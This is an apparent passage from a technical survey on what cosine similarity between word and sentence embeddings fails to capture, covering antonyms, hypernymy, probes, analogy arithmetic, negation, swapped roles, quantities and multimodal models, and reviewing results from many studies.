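People use opposites to talk about the same things. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), which describes a collection of Turkish word relations, gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold". The surrounding words are the same, so these sentences push the embeddings of "hot" and "cold" together. Synonyms share contexts too, so the amount of overlap does not show whether two words are synonyms or opposites.

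*Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists the nearest neighbours of some words in the static GloVe embeddings. The five words nearest to "east" were "west", "north", "south", "southeast" and "northeast". Those nearest to "expensive" included "cheaper" and "inexpensive" as well as "pricey" and "costly".

Newer models still have this problem. Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, plotted the cosines of thousands of synonym and antonym pairs in several models, including embedding models from OpenAI, and the two distributions looked much alike. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), which describes building a very large graph of Turkish synonyms, reports that members of the same category, such as "cat" and "dog", can also score as high as synonyms. A program that treats every pair above some cosine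 as synonyms will therefore also accept opposites and members of the same category.

Whether a high cosine between opposites is a mistake depends on what the score is used for. Luisto quotes a definition of antonyms as words that share all their contextually relevant properties but one. "Hot" and "cold", for example, are both adjectives, both describe temperature and both apply to soup. A high cosine is correct by the standard of WordSim-353, whose raters had to count opposites as similar, but it is a serious error in a booking system that has to find out whether a customer wants a cheap restaurant or an expensive one.

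### One difference among many dimensions

The cosine adds up agreement over all dimensions, so a difference in one of them hardly changes it. Suppose two embeddings have 100 components, each either 0.1 or −0.1. Both then have length 1, so their cosine equals their dot product. Each component where they match adds 0.01, and each where they differ subtracts 0.01. If they differ in one component, the cosine is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If they differ in ten, it is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. It reaches 0 when they differ in half of their components.

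The components need not be equal in size. If two embeddings are identical except that some components have opposite signs, their cosine is 1 − 2p, where p is the share of the squared length in those components. If a single such component held 36 per cent of the squared length, the cosine would be 0.28. A model could therefore separate opposites by cosine, but only by giving the property on which they differ far more weight than one property among many would normally get.

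The dimensions of real embeddings rarely stand for single properties, but rotating the embeddings can make many dimensions roughly do so. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, did this with independent component analysis (ICA). They whitened 300-dimensional GloVe embeddings, rotated them to make the axes as statistically independent as possible, and then scaled every embedding to length 1. They named each axis after the words with the highest values on it. The cosine similarity of two words is then the sum of 300 products, where each product multiplies the two words' values on one axis.

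"Ultraviolet" has a value of 0.535 on the axis labelled "spectrum", and "light" has 0.554. The product is 0.296, about 60 per cent of the two words' cosine of 0.485. The "chemistry" axis adds 0.030, and the "boxing" axis adds 0.014, presumably because "light" occurs in the names of weight classes. The cosine of "ultraviolet" and "spacecraft" is 0.260, of which 0.155 comes from an axis for space. The two pairs are therefore similar in different ways, which the cosines alone do not show.

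Rotating the axes does not change the cosine, but it does change how much each axis contributes to it. Yamagiwa and colleagues offer some evidence that their axes are not arbitrary. They applied the method separately to GloVe and four transformers, and more than 100 axes had matching content in all five. But they decomposed the cosines of whitened embeddings, which generally differ from the cosines of the original embeddings, and their examples do not include opposites.

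No one has found a single axis for oppositeness. "Hot" and "cold" differ in temperature, while "east" and "west" differ in direction. Luisto cites a 2021 proposal that opposites agree in most dimensions and differ in a few important ones, which vary from pair to pair. If so, reweighting the dimensions once for the whole vocabulary will not be enough to separate opposites from synonyms.

### Broader and narrower terms

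*HyperLex* (2016) collected ratings of 2,616 word pairs from more than 600 people to see how strongly people distinguish the two directions. Each question was "Is X a type of Y?", and final scores run from 0 to 10.

| Pair | Score as written | Score reversed |
|---|---|---|
| spinach, vegetable | 10.0 | 0.55 |
| reptile, animal | 9.87 | 1.17 |
| computer, machine | 9.83 | 2.43 |
| disagreement, conflict | 8.78 | 8.67 |

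People gave the expected order the higher score in 89 per cent of word pairs one step apart in WordNet, a large database of English word relations, and in 96 per cent of pairs three steps apart. The ratings also separated the other relations, averaging 6.83 for synonyms, 3.54 for members of the same category, 1.47 for opposites and 0.85 for unrelated words.

Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it cannot show which of two words is the broader term, but it can help find candidate pairs, since a broader and a narrower term are usually similar. *Hypernyms under Siege* (2016) includes it for this reason among the measures it tests for detecting hypernyms (broader terms). Identifying the broader term requires an asymmetric measure, which treats the two words differently. Such a measure can use the idea, described in *Hierarchical Embeddings for Hypernymy Detection and Directionality* (2017), that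 broader terms occur in more general contexts. According to the survey *Distributional Measures of Semantic Distance* (2012), asymmetric measures usually make the generic word more similar to the specific one than the other way round. The survey also warns that asymmetry can be harmful in the many tasks that supply two words in no particular order.

Another approach is to train a classifier on the embeddings of both words, but *Hierarchical Embeddings for Hypernymy Detection and Directionality* says it is unclear whether such classifiers learn which word is the broader term. A classifier could get many answers right just by learning that "animal" and "vehicle" tend to be the broader term. It would then also accept "spoon" as a kind of "animal". Testing on words absent from the training data partly guards against this.

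### What a probe can find

In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) compared probes with cosines in three language models: the small Pythia-70M and GPT-2, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters. They drew 1,000 word pairs from WordNet for each of five classes (synonyms, antonyms, broader terms, narrower terms and unrelated words). They trained the probes on 80 per cent of the pairs and tested them on the rest. As a safeguard, they let no word appear in both parts.

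They put each pair into three neutral sentences, such as "The word A relates to B". At every layer, they averaged the model's contextual embeddings over the sentence and trained a linear probe to choose among the five classes. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer for each relation.

| Relation | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
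| Antonyms | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Narrower terms | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Broader terms | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Synonyms | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Unrelated words | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

Opposites were the easiest relation for the probe to detect, although cosine similarity does worst on them. Diera and Scherp chose the best layer by its test results, which slightly inflates the figures, but the averages over all of Llama's layers were still 0.91 for opposites and 0.72 for synonyms. Spelling may have helped the probe with some opposites, such as "ethical" and "unethical", but they don't report testing how much it helped.

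Cosine similarity separated the relations between words poorly or not at all. In Pythia, the cosines for synonyms and antonyms differed modestly in the input embedding table, but the difference vanished in later layers. In GPT-2 and Llama, the average cosines were nearly the same for every relation, though a slight difference returned at Llama's last layer.

This is good evidence that a model can contain information about a relation that its cosines do not reflect, but the comparison was uneven. Diera and Scherp computed the cosines without the sentences they had used for the probes. The probes' input also contained both words, so the network could already have related one to the other. Giving Llama only the two words, without the sentence, lowered the probes' best accuracy, averaged over the relations, from 0.84 to 0.74, so the sentences explain at most part of the gap. As in other crowded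 spaces, average cosines can also be similar even when their ordering is correct, and a rank-based test would have detected such an ordering. Unlike sentence-embedding models, these three models were also not trained to compare texts.

Diera and Scherp tested direction by swapping the two words in each test sentence and reversing the expected label (broader or narrower). On Llama, accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.81 for pairs originally labelled broader and from 0.89 to 0.65 for pairs originally labelled narrower, so the probe still recovered a good deal about direction. They conclude that the models encode hierarchy asymmetrically. But the two sets contained different words, so the probe may have partly learned which words were typical of each set.

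Finding information with a probe does not show that the model uses it. Diera and Scherp also used sparse autoencoders, extra networks that rewrite a hidden list as a much longer list of features, most of them zero. For each relation, they picked the features with the most weight in a probe, at most 1 per cent of the total. Adding the antonym features to unrelated pairs in Llama raised the share that the probe labelled as antonyms by 79 percentage points. When they removed these features from real antonym pairs, 62 per cent of the pairs lost their correct label. In the two smaller models, the effects were weak or unstable. The tests measured changes only in the probe's answers, and some effect was to be expected because the features were chosen by their weight in the probe. Diera and Scherp leave open whether Llama relies on these features when it predicts words.

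Some classifiers can also tell synonyms from antonyms using embeddings computed one word at a time. Luisto trained classifiers on the difference between the two words' embeddings. When training and test pairs shared no words, a linear classifier did no better than guessing, with 49 per cent accuracy for word2vec and 52 per cent for OpenAI's larger model. A small neural network reached 65 and 85 per cent.

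The linear classifier failed because oppositeness is symmetric, so "hot" minus "cold" and "cold" minus "hot" should get the same label. But these two differences point in exactly opposite directions, and a linear formula that gives one a high score gives the other a low one. The neural network does not have this restriction. Some of its success still came from familiar words, because its accuracy was higher, at 81 and 91 per cent, when the same words could appear in training and test pairs.

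### Analogy arithmetic

Differences between embeddings first became famous through analogies. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) reported in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* that subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a list of numbers whose nearest word is "queen". Many people took this to show that a relation such as male to female corresponds to the same difference between embeddings for every pair of words related in that way. If so, embeddings would contain relations that the cosine between two words cannot express.

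Mikolov and colleagues mentioned in passing that their search excluded the words in the question. When Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, allowed every word as an answer, the nearest word was the one being changed ("king" in "man is to king as woman is to") in 93 per cent of cases, and "woman" or its counterpart in another 5 per cent. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, found that allowing the question's words reduced accuracy on the standard test from 74 to 21 per cent. They also pointed out that a program that completes "man is to doctor as woman is to" with "nurse" may have been barred from answering "doctor".

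Excluding the input words is reasonable in a puzzle, but the remaining answer may just be the nearest neighbour. When Linzen ignored the step and took the word closest to a singular noun, that word was its plural 70 per cent of the time. Taking the step in the wrong direction still gave the right plural in 45 per cent of cases. Over all categories, though, the full method beat the nearest neighbour by 36 percentage points in the same model, so the step did contribute something.

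In *Analogies minus analogy test*, Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) compared the steps from one word to the other in correctly matched pairs, such as France–Paris and China–Beijing, with the steps in mismatched pairs, such as France–Beijing and China–Paris. Even mismatched steps are somewhat parallel, because countries and capitals occupy different regions of the space. The model has encoded which capital belongs to which country only if the correct steps are more parallel. The paper reports the result as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen similarity between correct steps exceeds one between mismatched steps, where 0.5 is guessing. For word2vec, the AUROC was 0.85 for inflections such as plurals, 0.68 for derived words, 0.56 for facts about the world such as capitals, and 0.54 for relations such as synonymy and antonymy.

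Grammatical relations, then, correspond to fairly regular steps between word vectors, while relations of meaning hardly do. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory that helps explain the contrast. It treats a word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, and assumes that each attribute multiplies the word's chance of appearing near a given other word by its own factor. Because PMI is a logarithm, it turns this product into a sum. Changing one attribute therefore moves every word by the same step, whatever its other attributes, so "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" form a parallelogram.

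Pairs of opposites do not all differ in the same attribute, so the theory gives no reason to expect the same vector offset between the words in each pair. *Words, Concepts, and the Geometry of Analogy* (2016) reports a failure consistent with this. Word2vec completed the analogy "mouse is to elephant as ___ is to big" with "huge" instead of "small".

### Training on lists of synonyms and opposites

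Opposites that text alone leaves too close together can be separated by adding information from a dictionary. Mrkšić and colleagues did this with counter-fitting, which adjusts finished word embeddings. It pushes listed antonyms apart until their cosine is 0 or below and pulls listed synonyms towards a cosine of 1, while penalising words that drift away from their original neighbours. Their lists contained 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs for a vocabulary of about 76,000 words.

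Afterwards, the nearest neighbours of "east" were "eastward", "eastern" and "easterly", and "cheaper" and "inexpensive" were no longer among the neighbours of "expensive". GloVe's rank correlation with SimLex-999 rose from 0.41 to 0.58. WordNet antonyms alone raised it to 0.52 and synonyms alone to 0.46, so the antonyms contributed more to the gain. A stronger set of embeddings, already improved by training on paraphrases, rose from 0.69 to 0.74.

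Some of this gain could come from test pairs that were on the lists. To look for wider effects, Mrkšić and colleagues examined 17 of the stronger set's worst errors. Counter-fitting repaired eight, and five of those pairs, including "cat" and "lion", were on neither list, so moving one word evidently moves others too. But the method needs existing lists, which is a serious obstacle in languages with few such resources. The Turkish project instead trained a classifier to label pairs as synonyms, antonyms or members of the same category.

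The lists also reflect a decision about which words should count as different. For a restaurant-booking system, Mrkšić and colleagues added "Chinese" and "Indian" as antonyms, because a customer who asks for one does not want the other. The system followed customers' requests with 73.4 per cent accuracy when its dictionary of rephrasings was drawn from the adjusted GloVe embeddings, against 72.5 per cent with the original embeddings. In a general search engine, the same change might hide useful results. A cosine of 0 between "hot" and "cold" is also what one would expect between "hot" and a word unrelated to temperature, so one can no longer tell from the adjusted score that opposites belong to the same subject.

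## Whether sentence embeddings register negation, changed roles and changed quantities

Replacing one word with its opposite can reverse a sentence's meaning. An instruction in a drug trial might read "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness". Changing "Withhold" to "Administer" would keep people with a possible heart problem on the drug. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found that one embedding model gave the two versions a cosine of 0.9608.

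*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a negated sentence was closer to the original than a harmless rewording was. The original, a 44-word sentence about grants, begins by saying that additional funding "may be available". Using the sentence-embedding model SONAR, changing the phrase to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while changing it to "may not be available" gave 0.98.

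These two examples do not establish that embeddings ignore negation, though many people draw that conclusion from examples like them. In the grants example, the rewording added two words and the negation only one, so the scores may just reflect how much text changed. "May be available" and "may not be available" don't contradict each other, since both are true of funding that nobody has decided on yet. A cosine of 0.96 is also hard to interpret without knowing how the same model scores other pairs.

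### Reversals change few words and paraphrases change many

Frias identified a general problem with such examples. Reversing a sentence's meaning usually involves adding or swapping a word or two, but restating it faithfully often involves replacing most of the words. He measured lexical overlap as the share of all distinct words in two texts that appear in both. The two drug instructions share 10 of 12 words, an overlap of 0.83. "Do not give the trial medication to anyone complaining of a tight chest" means much the same as the original, but the two share only "the" and "chest", 2 of 22 words, an overlap of 0.09. In Frias's material, natural reversals overlapped with the original by about 0.72 on average, and full rewordings by about 0.06.

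A test that compares reversals with rewordings therefore also compares high word overlap with low word overlap. If the reversals get higher cosines, one cannot tell whether the model missed the change of meaning or the shared words outweighed it. Blair and colleagues deliberately built this difference in overlap into their rewritten opinions. Frias's comparison also had it. He found that reversals moved the embedding less than rewordings did in all 180 cases he checked, and at first treated this as a main finding, but he dropped the claim after learning from a review that the overlap differed.

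To separate the two influences, he used a set of 20 short texts, each with four variants, making 80 pairs. The variants either keep or reverse the decision that the text expresses, and either share most of its words or few of them. For the invented instruction "Stop the drug for anyone with chest tightness", the four variants could be:

| | Most words shared | Few words shared |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | Halt the drug for anyone with chest tightness | Patients whose chests feel tight must come off the medication |
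| Opposite decision | Continue the drug for anyone with chest tightness | Patients whose chests feel tight must stay on the medication |

Half of the texts were hypotheses, where the task was to decide whether two of them make the same claim, and half were constraints, where the task was to decide whether a rewritten constraint still holds. Frias tested seven embedding models, two of them in two settings each, so each comparison has 18 results, from nine configurations on two tasks.

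The natural comparison is between the bottom left of the table and the top right. Frias reports it as an AUROC, here the chance that a pair with the same decision has a higher cosine than a pair with opposite decisions. The AUROC was never above 0.040, and in 13 of the 18 results it was 0.000, meaning that the pair with opposite decisions had the higher cosine in all 100 possible comparisons. When he compared only pairs with similar overlap, the same configurations scored between 0.440 and 0.815, so the near-zero scores came mostly from the choice of pairs.

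The balanced comparison also shows large differences between models. The model used in the drug example scored 0.535 on one task and 0.440 on the other, which is no better than guessing. But the two strongest models, bge and mxbai, scored between 0.79 and 0.90 when Frias compared complete reversals with paraphrases that had the same word overlap, about 72 per cent. It is therefore wrong to say that embeddings in general ignore negation, though particular models may.

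These figures are rough, because each of the four kinds of variant has only ten pairs per task and one annotator labelled them all. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the best score, 0.90, runs from 0.73 to 1.00, and only 8 of the 18 results for complete reversals were clearly better than guessing. The texts are also short software and clinical instructions from a single project. The finding about the natural comparison is firmer, since it was almost the same in every configuration.

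Frias concludes that the cosine follows wording far more strongly than meaning. As a check on his method, he measured how well the cosine separated high from low word overlap when the decision stayed the same, and the AUROC was at least 0.975 in every case. He acknowledges that this figure depends on how far apart he set the two levels of overlap. With a much smaller difference in overlap, the AUROC fell to between 0.62 and 0.93, not very different from the better models' AUROC for decisions.

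Even a model that separates reversals from paraphrases may be hard to use with a fixed cutoff. The best cutoffs for pairs with high and low overlap differed by 0.11 to 0.56, depending on the model and task. The drug example comes from a working program that was supposed to catch altered instructions. It flagged none of the 56 altered instructions because its cutoff was 0.60 and they all scored above 0.83.

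Word overlap is easy to measure, so one could try to correct the cosine for it. Frias fitted a formula combining the cosine and the overlap to the 80 pairs, then tested it on two other sets of altered and faithfully reworded instructions. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on altered and on faithful instructions, was 75 per cent on the first set and 53 per cent on the second; guessing would give 50. A separate session wrote the second set, and the overlap in its faithful rewordings ranged from almost zero to nearly 80 per cent. The relation between overlap and meaning evidently depends on who wrote the text, so a correction that works for one author may fail for another. However, the two sets contained only 5 and 10 faithful rewordings, so both accuracies could easily be far off.

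### Inserting a single word

Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, hold the number of changed words constant in a simpler way. They make two versions of each sentence in a collection, one with an article such as "the" inserted at a random place and one with "not" inserted instead. The article should hardly affect the meaning. They compute the cosine of each version with the original sentence and plot the two sets of cosines as smooth curves, which they call Concept Separation Curves. If a model registers negation, the curve for "not" should lie at lower cosines than the curve for articles. The area that the curves share is 0 if they are completely separate and 1 if they coincide.

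They tried this on Dutch and English texts, using the Dutch words for "not" and "the" in the Dutch texts. The table gives the shared area for four methods on short Dutch descriptions of job skills and on English survey questions.

| Method | Dutch skills | English survey |
|---|---|---|
| GroNLP, trained on Dutch | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| LaBSE, trained on many languages | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| TF-IDF, a weighted word count | 0.30 | 0.45 |
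| MPNet, trained on English | 0.98 | 0.98 |

GroNLP separated the two kinds of change almost perfectly in the language it was trained on. TF-IDF also did fairly well, although it only counts words, giving more weight to rare ones, and has no information about how "not" changes a sentence's meaning. It probably succeeded because "not" is rarer than "the" in these texts, so inserting it changes the weighted counts more. A model can therefore separate the two kinds of change without registering that the sentence now means the opposite.

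*PSF-Med* (2026) studied how medical image-reading models respond to reworded questions. It used embeddings from BioClinicalBERT, a model trained on clinical text, to compare questions with paraphrases that kept their clinical meaning. Paraphrases that used negation were further from the original on average (a distance of 0.274) than paraphrases that swapped individual words (0.237). The embeddings may be sensitive to negating words even where the meaning stays the same, but the study did not match the paraphrases for the number of words changed.

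Another reason to doubt the MPNet result is that many of its cosines were near −1, which would mean that adding one article almost reversed the embedding's direction. Keuren and colleagues conclude that the model is extremely sensitive to the position of words. Other studies find no such reversals in sentence-embedding models based on MPNet, so the set-up may have been faulty. Random insertion also produces many ungrammatical sentences, such as "giving not orders", and a model's response to these may be weak evidence of how it handles ordinary negation.

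Their results on sentence length are more useful, and show that the curves overlapped more when longer sentences were included. For English web text, the curves for LaBSE shared 0.36 of their area with short sentences and 0.56 with longer ones included. For Dutch web text, the shared area for GroNLP rose from 0.09 to 0.29. Inserting one word changes a long sentence's embedding less than a short one's, even though a "not" in the main clause reverses the meaning of either just as completely. This probably helps explain the very high cosines in the 44-word grants example.

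### Who did what to whom

Swapping two nouns can change a sentence's meaning without changing which words it contains. An average of static embeddings cannot register such a swap, but a sentence-embedding model can. In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) tested how reliably such models do so.

Their program converts a sentence into a diagram of who does what to whom, changes one element of the diagram, and turns it back into a sentence. For example, it can turn "The snake bites the tiger" into "The tiger bites the snake" by swapping the biter and the bitten. A separate model then checks the result, and the program keeps only sentences that very probably contradict the original. Two people examined 200 of the altered sentences and agreed that the meaning had changed in nearly all of them.

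Each test uses an original sentence, an altered version and a true paraphrase, such as "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent". An embedding model makes an error when the altered sentence's cosine similarity to the original is at least as high as the paraphrase's. The table shows how often this happened across 29 models and about 13,000 sentences.

| Change to the sentence | Errors (%) |
|---|---|
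| A word replaced by its opposite | 31.0 |
| A statement negated | 29.2 |
| Two roles swapped | 20.8 |
| A detail removed | 10.3 |
| A word replaced by a broader term | 8.7 |

The models scored a sentence with swapped roles as closer to the original than a paraphrase 21 per cent of the time. If cosines depended only on shared words, this would happen with almost any paraphrase that used a new word, so most of the time the embeddings must have registered who did what. The error rate is still high for anyone who needs to know, for example, which party sued the other.

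The study also gives independent evidence that lexical overlap matters. Its paraphrases come from two collections. In PAWS, a sentence and its paraphrase share most of their words, with an average word similarity of 0.9. In the other collection, written by ChatGPT, the average is 0.4. Li, Michail and colleagues gave each model a combined score out of 1 for preferring the paraphrases. The 29 models averaged 0.91 on PAWS and 0.58 on the ChatGPT collection, and every model scored lower on the ChatGPT collection. LaBSE fell from 0.97, the best result on PAWS, to 0.54. The collections also differ in subject matter, so overlap may not account for the whole drop, but the result agrees with Frias's and is based on far more sentences.

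The models' rankings on this test correlated only moderately (rank correlation 0.54) with their rankings on MTEB, a large collection of tasks such as search and sentence similarity. One of the best small models on MTEB at the time ranked in the bottom half on this test. Sentence pairs that share nearly all their words but reverse the meaning are rare in most benchmarks, so failing on them hardly lowers a model's overall score.

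### Quantities

The sentences "blood pressure is 120/80" and "blood pressure is 180/110" differ only in their numbers, but the second describes a patient who may need urgent treatment. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested whether embeddings preserve such differences. They wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. For "Which stocks have a P/E ratio above 200?", the correct answer might be "Stock ABC has a P/E of 220" and the incorrect one "Stock ABC has a P/E of 180". A model was correct if the question had a higher cosine with the correct answer than with the incorrect one.

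Accuracy averaged 54 per cent across 13 embedding models and 18 number formats, where guessing would give 50. Models built from large language models averaged 56 per cent, and smaller ones 51. Accuracy averaged 62 per cent for numbers such as 0.8 and exactly 50 for four-digit whole numbers, which models often split into several pieces. The best single result was 74 per cent. Further training on financial text did not make Fin-E5 more accurate than the model it came from.

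This is strong evidence against using the cosine to answer such questions, but weaker evidence that the embeddings lack the numbers. Because 180 and 220 are equally far from 200, the two answers would tie if a model recorded every quantity perfectly and the cosine compared quantities by their closeness. The cosine can favour the right answer only if the embedding of "above 200" points towards larger numbers and the embedding of "below 200" towards smaller ones. Embeddings can capture similarity without encoding this kind of numerical comparison.

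Deng and colleagues found that the models were clearly more accurate on "above" questions than on "below" questions. A model that always preferred the answer with the larger number would get every "above" question right and every "below" question wrong, scoring 50 per cent overall. A mild preference for larger numbers could explain part of the difference, and would mean that the embeddings contain some information about size. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, probes recovered relations between measurements better than cosine similarity did, which also suggests that embeddings contain such information.

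The surrounding words also make a changed number harder to detect. Deng and colleagues put each number from 1 to 1,000 into the same long sentence about a shareholding and compared neighbouring numbers. Nearly all the cosines were close to 1, which seems right for 500 and 501, since the two sentences mean almost the same thing. Better evidence of a problem is that most models became more accurate when the questions and answers were shortened to little more than the numbers, as in "Which number is above 200?" with "220" and "180". The number contributes only a small part of a long sentence's embedding, and the cosine combines that part with everything else.

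### Weakened obligations

Changing "must" to "should" can turn a rule into advice. Frias tested whether cosine similarity detects such changes, using the model from the drug example and the two sets of instructions on which he had tried his correction for overlap. The AUROC here is the chance that a faithful rewording has a higher cosine than an altered instruction. For weakened obligations, it was 0.000 on the first set and 0.125 on the second. For changed quantities or units, it was 0.160 and 0.067, and for negation it was 0.433 and 0.442. Frias concludes that weakened obligations and changed quantities are more dangerous than negation, which is usually blamed.

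His own argument about overlap undermines this ranking. Changing "must" to "should" alters one word, while the faithful rewordings in these sets usually changed many, so the ranking rests on the natural comparison rather than the balanced one. The model he used was also one of those that failed to separate reversals from paraphrases even at matched overlap. A fairer test would compare a sentence such as "Participants must report pain at once" with both "Participants should report pain at once" and "Participants must report pain immediately". Until someone runs such a test on several models, the result shows only that a high cosine does not guarantee that a reworded obligation is as strong as the original.

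### Training on negation and hedging

Extra training might teach a model to keep a sentence apart from its negation if ordinary training does not. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write variations on about 31,000 sentences. For each sentence they kept four versions negated in different ways, such as with "not", "no", a prefix like "un-", or a verb with the opposite meaning, and two hedged versions, which add uncertainty with words such as "probably". They then gave all-mpnet-base-v2, a widely used sentence-embedding model, further contrastive training to move each sentence's embedding closer to those of its hedged versions and further from those of its negated ones.

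The table shows cosines with the sentence "Global warming is real" before and after this training.

| Sentence | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A flat denial, which calls global warming a hoax | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| A cautious doubt, which calls the evidence insufficient | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| A firm agreement, which begins "There is no doubt" | 0.78 | 0.85 |

Before the training, the flat denial was closest to the original. Afterwards, the order of closeness to the original was sensible. "There is no doubt" moved closer, so the training had not simply pushed away every sentence containing "no".

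Truong and colleagues also used NevIR, a search test in which each item has two queries that differ in negation and two documents, one suited to each query. A model gets credit only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries, so guessing gives 25 per cent. The model scored 8.1 per cent before the training and 40.6 per cent after it. A model can score below chance if it is not very sensitive to negation, because it then ranks the same document first for both queries and gets one of them wrong.

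Along with this gain, the model's score fell from 43.1 to 35.8 on ordinary search tasks and from 80.3 to 77.5 on sentence similarity. When Truong and colleagues replaced the hedged sentences with the original training pairs, the search score fell even further, so the hedged sentences seem to have preserved some of the model's other abilities. Part of this trade-off may be unavoidable. A search for a subject should usually return both texts that assert a claim about it and texts that deny it, and training a model to separate the two makes this harder. Mrkšić and colleagues' adjusted word embeddings raise the same difficulty for opposites.

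The training may also fail to help a model detect weakened obligations, or even make them harder to detect. It teaches the model to place "I will probably go to school" close to "I will go to school". Frias mentions this kind of training as a possible basis for better checks, but a model that has learned to overlook "probably" might also overlook a change from "must" to "should". Truong and colleagues did not test obligations.

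### Images and sounds

Some models embed pictures and captions in the same space, so that a search for "a dog" returns the pictures whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the embedding of the text. CLIP, one such model, is good at finding objects but very bad at excluding them. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared CLIP's rankings of pictures for queries such as "a dog" and "no dog" and found a rank correlation of 0.94. For the "no" queries, a picture without the object scored higher than a picture with it about 12% of the time.

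They then looked for the negation inside the text embedding. They split the embedding of "no dog" into a part that lies along the embedding of "a dog" and a remainder at right angles to it. The score of a picture v is a dot product, so it splits in the same way:

v · t = v · t(dog part) + v · t(remainder)

Suppose the first term is 0.30 for a picture with a dog and 0.10 for one without, and the second term, the remainder, is −0.02 and 0.02. The remainder favours the right picture, the one without the dog, but the picture with the dog has the higher total, 0.28 against 0.12. Multiplying the remainder by 10 changes the totals to 0.10 and 0.30, so the picture without the dog has the higher one.

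CLIP gave similar results. Ranking pictures by the remainder alone put the right one first 68 per cent of the time, and multiplying the remainder by a large number raised the whole score's success rate from 12 to 66 per cent. So the embedding does register the negation, but with too little weight to affect the ranking. The method failed for "neither A nor B", because the remainder was higher for the right pictures only 17 per cent of the time. Reversing its sign would give 83 per cent, but one would first have to know that the text said "neither", which the embedding should have recorded.

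Five versions of CLIP with further training, mostly on negation, still scored between 9 and 19 per cent on "no" queries. Alshehri and colleagues conclude that the fault is in how a similarity score adds up evidence, and that retraining targets the wrong part of the system. Their program handles the logic outside the model instead. For the query "no dog", it uses a picture's score for "a dog" to estimate the probability that the picture contains a dog, then subtracts this from 1. It ranks the pictures correctly 89 per cent of the time, though the method requires knowing which words in the query are negated.

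Their conclusion about retraining is too general. Multiplying the remainder changes the text embedding but not the use of the dot product as the score, so a better-trained embedding could in principle achieve the same result. When Truong and colleagues trained a text model, its cosines did move in the right direction, though the training also had a drawback.

Models that match recordings with descriptions have a similar weakness. In *The Sound of Absence*, Kuan and Lee (2026) tested eight versions of such models on choosing the right description of a recording from four options. When the right description stated that a sound was absent, the models chose it 0.2 to 7.1 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. Such a description mentions a sound that isn't in the recording, so a model that matches mentioned sounds to the recording will avoid it. When the right description only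 named sounds that were present, accuracy was 41 to 85 per cent.

Kuan and Lee examined the text embeddings of five versions of one model, CLAP. They rescaled the cosines so that an unrelated description scores 0 and a paraphrase scores 1. Two descriptions that differed only in ending "with" or "with no" before the same sound scored 1.07, so the model placed them as close together as paraphrases. They also compared pairs of recordings that differed only in whether they contained the sound. When a query asked for the sound, the recording that had it scored higher by 0.072 on average. Excluding the sound in the query reduced this difference by three-quarters, to 0.018, but did not reverse it.

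Kuan and Lee blame the embeddings. They may be right, but their evidence consists of cosines and distances, which can be small even when an embedding contains the information, as with CLIP. They also subtracted a fifth of the excluded sound's embedding from the query's embedding. This raised one recent model's multiple-choice accuracy by more than 10 points, but changed the other models' accuracy by less than 4 and made little difference to searches. The method also requires telling the program which sound to exclude, so an improvement doesn't show that the original embedding contained that information.

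### Embedding or cosine

A failure is due to the embedding if no reasonable procedure could recover the missing distinction from it, and due to the cosine if some other procedure could. By this standard, much but not all of CLIP's trouble with "no" is due to the cosine, because giving more weight to the remainder recovers part of the negation, but 66 per cent is still well short of reliable. The failure with "neither" is due to the embedding.

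When word overlap is equal, the cosines of the strongest text-comparison models separate reversals from paraphrases, so both the embeddings and the scores reflect the distinction. But shared words also raise the cosine, and in ordinary writing a reversal usually shares more words with the original than a paraphrase does. Most models also register swapped roles, though not reliably. For the models that scored no better than chance in Frias's balanced test, the cosine alone cannot show whether the embedding lacks the distinction or the cosine fails to reflect it. Finding out would require training a probe on pairs matched for overlap, much as Blair and colleagues used a projection to recover opinions that the cosine had missed.

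Sentence embeddings contain some information about the size of quantities, but cosine similarity gives it little weight. Increasing that weight would not be enough for a question such as "above 200", because a symmetric score does not by itself distinguish numbers above 200 from those below it. The model would also have to be trained to embed questions differently from answers.

A system can avoid some of these problems by processing both texts together instead of comparing separate embeddings. Truong and colleagues asked Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, which of two documents was more relevant. It scored 74 per cent on NevIR without special training, against 41 per cent for their retrained embedding model. Llama 3 is far larger, which may explain part of the difference. But it can also use the query while processing the documents, whereas an embedding must be computed before anyone knows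 which details the comparison will depend on.

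## Whether text alone can link words to things

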